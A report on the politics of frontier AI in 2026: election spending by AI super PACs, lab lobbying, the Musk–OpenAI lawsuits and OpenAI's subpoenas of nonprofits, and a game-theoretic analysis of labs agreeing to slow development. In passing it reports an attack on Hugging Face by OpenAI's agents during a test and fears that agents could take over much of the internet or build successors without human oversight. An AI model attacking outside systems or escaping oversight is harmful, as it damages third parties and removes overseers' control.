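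Spending totals for a single race can also depend on which committees are counted. Some reports put spending for Graham at $4.1 million, while the $4.8 million total includes spending by both American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC with close links to Leading the Future.

Even the highest total was far below Elon Musk's spending. He put more than $445 million into the election, including $205 million in a failed attempt to elect Ken Paxton to the Senate from Texas, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Unlike the funds that choose candidates for their views on AI, Musk supported Republicans in general.

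### Lobbying by the labs

The labs have spent far less on lobbying than the networks have on elections. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported $2.11 million in federal lobbying and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). For the first three quarters combined, Anthropic reported $5.64 million and OpenAI $3.75 million. Leading the Future spent more than either company's total on opposing Bores alone.

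Older technology companies still outspend both labs on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than Anthropic spent in nine months. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

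Nvidia reported $2.15 million in lobbying spending for the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a combined total of about $7.5 million for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, although the amounts in their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using the definition of lobbying in tax law, while the labs used the one in the lobbying statute. Comparisons between Nvidia and the labs are therefore approximate.

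The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not what it asked for. Anthropic's covered chip export controls and children's online safety, among others. OpenAI's included safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. A larger lobbying budget shows that a company cares more about federal policy, but the company could be asking for stricter rules or weaker ones.

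### Measuring influence

Win rates are a poor measure of a fund's influence because a fund can raise its rate by choosing likely winners. White describes this as a "back the winners" strategy, in which crypto and AI groups give fairly small sums to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty. The strategy also makes a fund look formidable to politicians who hear only its win rate.

Winners do not always do what their backers want. After Leading the Future's spending in Florida, Donalds endorsed state AI regulation that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, has called for "federal guardrails". But a candidate's defeat can still serve a fund's purpose if it frightens others, and a fund that changed no votes in November might still have gained access to lawmakers.

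Evidence of influence would have to come from what legislators do. Researchers could record members' positions on AI before the networks spent any money, then look for changes in which bills those members sponsor, which amendments they support and how they vote. Researchers would also need to compare members who faced a real threat, such as a difficult primary, with similar members who did not. Otherwise they might credit a fund with persuading members it chose because they already agreed with it. Drafts and messages showing that a sponsor weakened or dropped a bill after a warning would be stronger evidence, because successful deterrence often keeps a bill from reaching a vote.

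Crypto offers a partial comparison. After Fairshake's success in 2024, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, which is consistent with Fairshake's money deterring opposition. But in September 2026 the Clarity Act, the industry's main bill, failed to advance in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, according to Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*. If fear of Fairshake had been decisive, the bill should have done better. Other factors affected both outcomes, so neither vote isolates the effect of the money.

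Legislators kept speaking about AI after Bores lost. The main federal proposals became stricter over the next five months, although the Hugging Face incident in July would have pushed them that way regardless of the election result. Politicians may also have feared voters more than the industry. In an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

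However, Leading the Future needs only 41 senators on its side, because the filibuster lets that many block a bill or demand changes to it. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted at this after the election. The group ended the campaign with just over $20 million and says it will keep spending in 2028. Senators undecided about an AI bill in 2027 may therefore still have reason to consider what happened to Bores.

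## Lawsuits, subpoenas and charges of hidden backing

In 2025, OpenAI responded to Elon Musk's lawsuit by demanding documents from at least seven small nonprofits that belonged to neither side. Like Musk, they objected to OpenAI's plan to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent, and OpenAI suspected that Musk or another competitor might be paying them. Some of the documents concerned AI safety bills, so the dispute also involved people who were trying to pass those bills.

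### Musk's claims and the 2026 trial

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then withdrew that suit and filed a new one in federal court in August. He said he had given $38 million to a charity and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had turned it into a business for their own benefit. In January 2026 he asked for $79 billion to $134 billion from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026).

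Musk's November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, but he dropped the fraud claims just before the trial and took only two to court, Fortune (2026) reported. He argued that OpenAI had misused money given for a particular purpose (breach of charitable trust) and that the defendants had kept benefits they had no fair right to (unjust enrichment).

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had left because he could not get control and was now trying to sabotage a competitor. The company also filed counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects, alleging in part that Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI in February 2025 had been a sham.

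After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates for the various counts, which IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* puts between August 2021 and August 2022. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on May 18 and dismissed the claims.

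The verdict form required jurors to skip the remaining questions on a claim once they found it had been filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that cites the court filings. So they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. On its website, OpenAI says the jury ruled against Musk after "carefully weighing all the evidence", which makes the verdict sound broader than it was. Musk called the verdict a technicality, which is closer to the truth, but he would not necessarily have won on the other questions.

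### The claims still in court

Musk promised to appeal. A party usually can't appeal until the judge has dealt with the whole case, so on May 19 he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq reported that the judge had not granted one and that Musk had not yet filed a notice of appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had already suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury.

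A second phase of the Oakland case concerns competition. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of discouraging investors from funding competitors and of giving each other exclusive deals on technology and computing power. In June the judge doubted these claims because competition in AI was so fierce, but she asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing them. On July 1 she appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* notes that OpenAI's counterclaims were also pending. Musk and xAI formally denied them in August.

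Musk's companies brought a separate antitrust case in Texas in August 2025, alleging that Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its phones shut out competitors such as xAI's chatbot, Grok. Apple settled in September 2026, but the claims against OpenAI continued (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). OpenAI has asked the judge to rule for it without a trial because its deal with Apple was not exclusive. Musk's companies replied in October that a jury should decide the question (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). Unless the judge agrees with OpenAI, the trial will start on March 15, 2027, and last three or four days (Infobae, 2026, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*).

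xAI has had less success with a third case, in which it accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring its staff. In June 2026 a San Francisco judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to take them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed.

### What the evidence made public

The founding emails and the sworn testimony about Altman's removal are now among the main sources for OpenAI's history. In a recorded deposition, the former executive Mira Murati said Altman had sown distrust among senior staff, though she had wanted him to remain CEO.

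Musk's testimony was awkward for him too. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that he admitted xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's lawyer also questioned him about his opposition to state AI regulation, a change from 2024, when he cautiously backed California's SB 1047.

Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright demanded Brockman's personal journal after extracts from it came out in Musk's case. In February 2026 OpenAI called the demand a "severe invasion of privacy", Law360 reported. OpenAI had demanded private communications from its critics six months earlier.

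The evidence could also matter to the state officials who approved OpenAI's new structure. In Metz and Rocha's *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead*, Peter Molk, a law professor at the University of Florida, says the case might give those officials a reason to look at the structure again. They can act without Musk, and the jury's finding about his delay does not bind them.

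### The campaign over OpenAI's structure

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit that controlled the business would have received shares but lost control. Investors wanted a more conventional company, while critics thought the public would lose charitable assets and a check on how OpenAI developed AI.

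Members of the public usually cannot sue to make a charity keep to its purpose. Enforcement is mainly up to state attorneys general, in this case those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. The critics therefore directed much of their campaign at these two officials.

Several groups objected to OpenAI's planned conversion to a for-profit company. Dozens of California charities, led by the San Francisco Foundation and others, asked the state's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that nonprofit control was essential to its mission. Later that month, former staff, law professors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Meta, a direct competitor, had also asked California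 to stop the conversion.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. They allowed a revised restructuring to go ahead that October, on these main terms:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors.
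- A safety committee of the Foundation kept the power to stop a model's release.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about important changes to its governance.

The campaign thus won a power to block releases more than a year before Congress had a serious bill proposing one. But that power lies inside OpenAI. The Foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, so in practice nearly the same people run the business and decide whether to restrain it.

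It is hard to say how much Musk contributed to this result. His bid probably strengthened the charities' argument that control of OpenAI was worth a lot of money. But in March 2025 the judge refused his request to halt the conversion while his case continued, and OpenAI did not credit him when it changed its plan. His support also gave OpenAI a way to question the independence of its other opponents.

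### AB 501

California's legislature briefly considered blocking OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. On March 24, 2025, Assembly member Diane Papan, a Democrat, put forward AB 501. It would have applied to startup nonprofits with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period, barring them from becoming business corporations or selling assets worth more than $100 million in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025). The text did not mention OpenAI, but few other organisations could have met the description.

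Ten days later, Papan replaced the whole text with rules on aircraft liens, creditors' claims on planes. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reports that she made the change without announcing it. Marcus, in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, repeated a rumour that Altman had called her shortly before. Marcus had signed a petition for the bill and offered no evidence for the rumour, so the call should not count as an explanation of the change.

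The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, or CANI, supported the bill, and OpenAI suspected it of acting for Musk. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said that critical groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who funded them, as The Decoder reported. It is reasonable to ask who funds a group that does not name its donors, but the lack of disclosure does not show who they are. Supporting the bill also did not require Musk's money. Marcus lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig among the petition's signers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed, which shows how easily an independent campaign can gain the support of a competitor's employee.

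### The subpoenas

In August 2025 OpenAI began sending subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. In an American lawsuit, either side can subpoena people outside the case if they may hold relevant documents.

Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, identified seven recipients, including CANI and the campaign group Ekō. Accounts of the other five give some idea of what OpenAI wanted:

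| Recipient | What OpenAI demanded | The group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee | All its funders, with dates and amounts, and documents on OpenAI's governance | Denied having Musk's money and did not produce everything |
| Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff | Documents on any role Musk had in founding it, and on SB 53 | Denied having Musk's money and refused to produce documents |
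| San Francisco Foundation | Its links with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta, and everything it held on OpenAI's structure | Called the demand a "fishing expedition" |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Documents on SB 1047 and AB 501 | No public answer in Field's account |
| Future of Life Institute | A broad set of documents | Called the demands "quite broad" |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Kwon later said that the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. The Decoder reported that he also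 called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit and said OpenAI was not suing Encode.

OpenAI had some reason to suspect its competitors. Musk had asked Zuckerberg about helping finance his bid, though Zuckerberg did not join, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But the case against the Midas Project was very weak. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Field that the group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, and that Musk would have to be "very thrifty" to be its patron. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

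The demands about legislation are the hardest to defend. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received a personal subpoena at his home while Encode was still working to pass SB 53. Documents about the bill might have helped OpenAI's counterclaims if Musk had secretly used Encode to promote a law that would hurt OpenAI, but OpenAI could have asked about his involvement first. It demanded all of Encode's communications on the bill, which could have revealed how an opponent lobbied and whom it had talked to. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested harmonising it with other standards. Calvin objected that OpenAI had suggested treating companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international safety agreements, which could have exempted OpenAI from important parts of the law.

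Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, was also uneasy. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought it could fight him using public information and engage constructively on bills such as SB 53. In August, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to gather evidence on Musk's takeover plans said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much the company was trying to obtain.

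### How an ally comes to look like an agent

Suppose a charity opposes a company's plan, and then the company's main competitor sues to stop the same plan. The charity has not changed its position, but the company now has a reason to ask whether the charity is working for the competitor. If so, the charity's emails would be evidence in the lawsuit. The company's lawyers can issue a subpoena without first proving that suspicion, and the charity must produce the documents, negotiate or ask a judge to intervene. Each option takes time and usually a lawyer, whether the company wants to intimidate the charity or sincerely believes in a conspiracy.

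A group's agreement with Musk was poor evidence that it worked for him. A foundation that protects charitable assets would probably have opposed the conversion even if Musk had never sued, so its opposition is almost no evidence that he funded it. A payment, a shared consultant or a draft written by his lawyers would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI could have limited its first request to such links. Johnston said he would have gladly answered a simple question about Musk's funding.

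The cost is also much harder for small nonprofits to bear than for OpenAI. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such requests might be appropriate between two huge companies but were "really oppressive" for nonprofits. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees, and compared its conduct with Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits that criticised X. A $25,000 legal bill, for example, would be trivial for OpenAI but would equal at least a third of what the Midas Project took in that year.

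### What the subpoenas cost the groups

The clearest documented loss is that every insurer Johnston approached after receiving his subpoena refused to cover him against legal costs. At least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. A watchdog without such cover has to be more careful about whom it criticises, because even a weak lawsuit could bankrupt it.

Evidence on legal bills is more limited. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A group without such help might have paid that much, but none of the seven has published a total. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that journalists were writing about the subpoenas instead of the restructuring. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

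The subpoenas could also have discouraged people from talking to the groups. The Midas Project had relied on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees for a report on the company, and full compliance would have exposed them. No former employee has publicly said the subpoenas stopped them from speaking, but anyone frightened into silence would be unlikely to say so.

In September 2025, Calvin talked to the San Francisco Standard about his subpoena, but he did not describe OpenAI's conduct over SB 53 in detail until Governor Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman that he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits. Encode kept lobbying for the bill in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban on superintelligence less than three weeks after receiving a subpoena on October 2. There is no public evidence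 that any of the seven groups dropped a campaign or withdrew support from a bill because of OpenAI's demands.

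## When competing labs agree on restraint

When the leaders of competing labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a joint standards body to set and check rules for the industry. Yet by early December no lab had accepted a limit on its pace that outsiders could enforce. Sincere fear of AI is not enough to produce such a limit, because what a lab should do also depends on what it expects its competitors to do.

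### Why labs that fear the same danger may still race

Suppose two labs must each choose whether to hold back or race. Points stand for everything a lab cares about, including profit and avoiding a catastrophe. Each lab gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a lab that holds back alone gets 0. The best choice depends on what a lab would get by racing alone. The table shows Lab A's points.

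| Lab A's choice | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI labs, each might get 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each lab still gains by breaking it. A regulator can change the result by taking 2 points from any lab that races. Racing then gets a lab 2 points if the other holds back and −1 if the other races, while holding back still gets it 3 or 0, so holding back is better in both cases.

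In an assurance game, racing alone pays only 2, perhaps because the lab fears what its own model might do. Lab A now wants to hold back if Lab B will. If p is the probability that Lab B complies, then:

**holding back pays 3p, and racing pays 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p**

Lab A does equally well by holding back or not when Lab B is 50% likely to comply, so holding back is worthwhile at that likelihood or higher. Lab A needs good enough evidence of what Lab B is doing, but it doesn't need a regulator to punish Lab B.

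The more competitors a lab has, the stronger its evidence must be that each will comply. Suppose Lab A has five competitors, and holding back pays off only if all five comply. If each is 90% reliable and they decide independently, the chance that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is high enough that Lab A should hold back. A small loss of trust in each competitor is enough to end the agreement, because at 85% each the chance falls to 44% and Lab A should race.

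Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry as a prisoner's dilemma, but some of the labs' statements fit an assurance game better. In September, Amodei wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In November, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards, NDTV Profit reported. However, a lab has reason to talk this way in either game, since it benefits when the others hold back. Support for a binding law is also consistent with both games, because two labs in a prisoner's dilemma are both better off under a law that restrains them both.

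### Agreements in 2023

The labs and their critics produced four joint documents or bodies in 2023, and none gave an outsider the power to check a lab's work.

| Date | Agreement | What it asked or promised | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Pause letter | Asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Nobody | No leading lab announced a pause |
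| May | Extinction statement, signed by Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis | Called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Nothing to check | Helped make the risk a respectable subject |
| July | Pledges by seven companies to the Biden White House | Inside and outside testing before release, protection of model weights, sharing of information on risks | Each company | Eight more companies joined in September |
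| July | Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Safety research and shared good practice | Its members | Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 |

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that studying the dangers of AI with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable objection if a pause would have been useful only for technical research, but governments could also have used the time to set up testing agencies and write laws, which the labs were still asking for three years later.

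### The G7 lunch and three proposals

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, Axios reported. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

Thirteen days later, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis joined the G7 leaders for a closed lunch in Évian, France. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," Altman told them, according to excerpts in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the lab leaders wanted the United States to lead a coalition on AI standards. An unnamed source told CNBC that Amodei wanted the coalition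 to cover access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane said afterwards that the countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum for setting standards. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) also reports that, according to an OpenAI official, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which proposed the forum. The lunch took place days after Washington cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, which gave other governments a reason to be wary of depending on an American-led system.

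By mid-July, each of the three men had published a plan of his own:

| | Amodei, June | Altman, July 1 | Hassabis, July 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), among others | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers |
| Who would run it | A federal agency, or private testers that the government authorises | Governments and independent experts, led by the US | A body paid for mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government |
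| Main duty | Compulsory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research | Shared standards and impartial analysis of risks | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release, compulsory once the tests work |
| Consequence for a lab that fails or refuses | The government can block or reverse a release | Loss of access to the shared technology | None at first; later, no release in the US |
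| By early December 2026 | Congress had passed no such law | Still a proposal | Three labs were planning a version without federal oversight |

The table draws on Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

Amodei's plan would change what a lab gains by racing to release a dangerous model, because the government could stop the release. Altman's would reward countries and companies that follow the rules, but someone would still have to detect violations. SiliconANGLE points out that violations are harder to detect in AI than in aircraft or nuclear plants, because labs train models inside data centres where outsiders see little. Analysts at Brookings urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil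 society took part and the results were enforceable.

Hassabis's plan would start by giving the labs better information about one another and add penalties later. It was the only one of the three plans to mention coordinating a slowdown among the labs if the situation became serious enough. The body he proposed would classify models as frontier by their scores on regularly updated tests, regardless of their country of origin or whether their weights were open, and would exempt all other models.

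Hassabis had asked for the least at the start, which may explain why his plan attracted the widest support. Axios reported that Altman and Musk praised it and that Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also endorsed it, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body to start work within months, ideally before the end of the year. The White House considered a similar plan that summer but did not adopt it.

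Later in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked Washington to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers he had talked to didn't want a pause, but wanted the companies to have the option later, with support from an outside party. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the petition is weaker evidence of employee pressure than the number of signatures suggests.

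### The September statements on pace

On September 9, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that another researcher, Jon Benton, had left Anthropic shortly before and criticised AI companies for "underinvesting in safety".

Amodei published his essay three days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if labs used the time for safety research.

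His plan had three steps:

- Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators. ABC News reported that they would have offices, badges and company laptops, and could check how Anthropic trained its models as well as the finished products. They had started work by November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and the voluntary White House accord of September 29 had recommended similar steps to other labs. In the assurance game, evaluators like these could raise each lab's confidence in the others. But they would have to work at every important lab and publish enough for competitors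 to trust them, and they could report a lab that broke its promise but not penalize it.

The other leaders supported Amodei in different terms. Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but the details needed work. Nadella backed outside auditors and wanted ways to make the effort "more than just talk", but insisted that no small group of companies should control AI. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Nadella's and Altman's posts.

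Musk said "Dario is right" but promised the least. He had suggested in July that competitors review one another's models before release, and he now added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would not address Amodei's main worry, labs using AI internally to build better AI. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, because that happened during a test.

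Two labs delayed some of their own work. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, and that its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

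These delays count against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which no lab holds back unless it would be penalized for going ahead. However, OpenAI had just caused a serious security incident, and a company in that position might stop to fix its systems whatever its competitors did. Even Anthropic's six-week delay was a small part of the extra year or two Amodei wanted. The delays also don't show whether the industry slowed down, since a lab can keep improving its existing models while it postpones a new one.

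Several people outside the three leading labs objected. President Trump refused to support a slowdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the warnings "irresponsible" and unscientific. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the biggest American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez competes with those labs, but his concern has some basis. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage, and if every company slows down equally, the leading ones stay ahead.

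Another difficulty is that Chinese labs could catch up while American labs hold back. Amodei wanted to prevent this with tighter export controls on chips and better protection against the theft of models. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called his plan an attempt to shut China out of AI governance. Export controls may well protect the American lead, but they make it harder to win China's cooperation on safety.

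Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thought a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. By November the United States had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would require less of either country than a ban on dangerous uses.

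### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body even before Amodei's essay appeared, people familiar with the talks told The Information (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. The companies tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It was still a plan in early December.

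Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the proposed authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Those auditors would presumably do much of the checking. Nobody had explained what would happen to a lab that ignored the standards.

The labs based the plan on FINRA, but it lacks the main source of FINRA's power. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in an analysis of Hassabis's proposal, and federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business, whereas a lab that left the Standards Authority could go on selling its models. The companies originally wanted federal oversight but dropped the idea after a White House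 plan stalled.

The body would still be useful in an assurance game. If certified auditors could confirm that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were following the same rules, each would have less reason to fear that the others were cheating. But Meta and xAI were not among the body's founders, and if the three founders need them to comply too, even perfect trust in one another would not be enough.

Axelrod's model of alliances would not predict three close rivals founding a voluntary body together. Their cooperation also fits poorly with the idea that close rivals cooperate mainly when they expect a binding law, unless the labs expect their standards to become law later. Hassabis did propose that voluntary standards come first and become law later. Amodei gave a more practical reason in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Passing laws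 takes time, so he wanted companies to work on standards while legislators worked on regulation.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Labs that agree to test their models for the same dangers can still compete on price, quality and speed. But if they agree that none of them will train a better model before a certain date, they have stopped competing on the thing customers care about most, and courts are likely to treat that agreement much more harshly.

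Labs that agree on restraint for safety reasons may still be liable under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves because, they argued, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A lab that agreed to a pause could argue that AI differs from engineering, or that a pause would make products safer without raising prices, but it would be taking a considerable legal risk.

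Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had raised in June. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver. According to Business Today, Lehane said the three companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. Altman wrote that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a law.

Anthropic and OpenAI may both be right, because they were talking about different things. Labs probably don't need an antitrust waiver to adopt common tests, but they might need one to jointly limit how fast they develop AI. OpenAI had itself lobbied on antitrust protection, which suggests it saw some legal risk too. A promise by the current administration not to prosecute would give only partial protection, because private companies and customers can also bring antitrust suits and claim triple damages. Congress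 could remove more of the risk by passing an exemption. The legal risk is real, but a company that would rather race can also use it as a respectable reason to avoid an agreement.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents.

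The words "where appropriate" let each company decide when to bring in outside testers. The text also set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so nobody could easily show that a signatory had broken its promise. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States or China. Sharing alerts could still be valuable, since one lab's incident may reveal a weakness in another's models. But a month later there was little evidence to show whether the signatories had changed anything.

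### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more measurable kind of agreement on November 22. Labs would promise not to build models beyond a certain capability until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

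A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of n tokens:

**perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)**

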